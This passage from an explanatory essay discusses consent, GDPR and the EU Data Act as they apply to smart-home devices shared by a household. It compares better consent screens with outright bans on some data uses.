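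Consent is only one of the legal grounds a company can have for storing personal data. A thermostat maker can store Ben's settings because it needs them to carry out its contract with him. It has no contract with Ana, so it may rely on its "legitimate interests" to store hers, and she can object. If a company does rely on consent, withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, and a regulator will look critically at a company that refuses a service to people unless they consent to something the service doesn't need. Voice recognition that identifies a particular person normally requires explicit consent. Children can consent to an online service on their own only from age 16, or from as young as 13 in some countries.

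The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives rights over data from connected products to their "users", meaning people who own a product or have a contract that lets them use it, as a tenant may. A user can ask for a thermostat's readings free of charge and have the manufacturer pass them to another company, such as an energy adviser. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must make such data directly accessible where feasible.

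| | GDPR | Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has rights | Anybody the data are about, including Ana's mother | The owner, or somebody with a contract to use the device |
| Which data | Personal data, including inferences about a person | Readings that the device generates, but not what the company infers from them |
| Main rights | To see the data, have errors corrected, object and, in some cases, have the data erased | To get the data and send them to another company |
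| Weak point in a shared home | The company may not be able to tell who turned the dial | The user may receive data about other people |

If Ana's mother asks for her data, the manufacturer can reply that it can't identify her. She would then have to give it more information about herself, such as the dates of her visit, to find out what it holds. If Ben asks for the readings, they will include the hours when Ana was at home. The Data Act lets a company give a user somebody else's personal data only if the GDPR provides a ground for it, but a motion sensor doesn't record whose movements it detected. An abusive partner could therefore use the same right that frees Ben from one manufacturer to get a record of when the house was empty.

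The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR but not the Data Act, so only the first column would apply to a British family.

### Better requests or outright bans

Most of the remedies so far involve better consent. Vizio had to put its request outside the privacy policy, and Samsung and LG had to make theirs clear. Designers can go further by asking about one purpose at a time, when it first matters, and by making "no" as easy to press as "yes", which consent screens on home devices often fail to do. This approach respects people's different wishes. Ana's uncle Leo may be glad for a company to analyse his movements if it notices when he has fallen, and a ban on such analysis would take that away from him.

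The first argument against relying on consent is that privacy policies take too long to read. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated that an American who read the policy of every website they visited would need about 201 hours a year. Smart-home devices add more policies. If Ana and Ben's devices come with 20 policies that take 15 minutes each to read, and companies revise them twice a year, each person in the house needs ten hours a year to read the revisions. Shorter notices don't solve this, because a notice short enough to read leaves out details that matter. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this conflict between brevity and detail the transparency paradox.

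Reading the terms is also easier than judging the harm that could follow from accepting them. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that people can't weigh the harm of one disclosure, because harm often comes from combining many of them years later. He calls this a dilemma because the obvious alternative, banning some uses of data even when people agree to them, is paternalistic and denies them the freedom to consent.

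That objection is weaker in a shared home than on a website that one person visits alone. Under Dworkin's definition, interference is paternalistic only if it protects the person whose choice it restricts. A law that stopped Ben from selling a record of what the living-room television shows would mostly protect Ana, their son and their guests, who never agreed to the sale. Laws against smoking in shared workplaces restrict smokers for a similar reason, so justifying them doesn't require proof that smokers can't judge their own interests.

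A reasonable rule would let people consent to uses that mainly affect themselves and that they can undo, and would bar uses that expose other people or can't be undone. Leo could consent to his fall detection if he lives alone. The rule would bar selling profiles of a whole household or keeping a visiting child's voice to train a product. A thermostat that learns a schedule and keeps it inside the house needs little more than a notice on the wall.

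Bans have drawbacks too. Whoever decides which uses to forbid will sometimes be wrong and may be guided by politics. The LG settlement includes consent screens and one flat prohibition, on transferring viewing data to the Chinese Communist Party. Texans can't waive that prohibition, but they can still agree to let LG use their viewing data for advertising, which is likely to affect far more of them. Somebody also has to check compliance with a ban, just as much as with an opt-out. It took a laboratory with 12 televisions to notice that data was still being sent after an opt-out, and a television that does this could also keep sending data after a ban.
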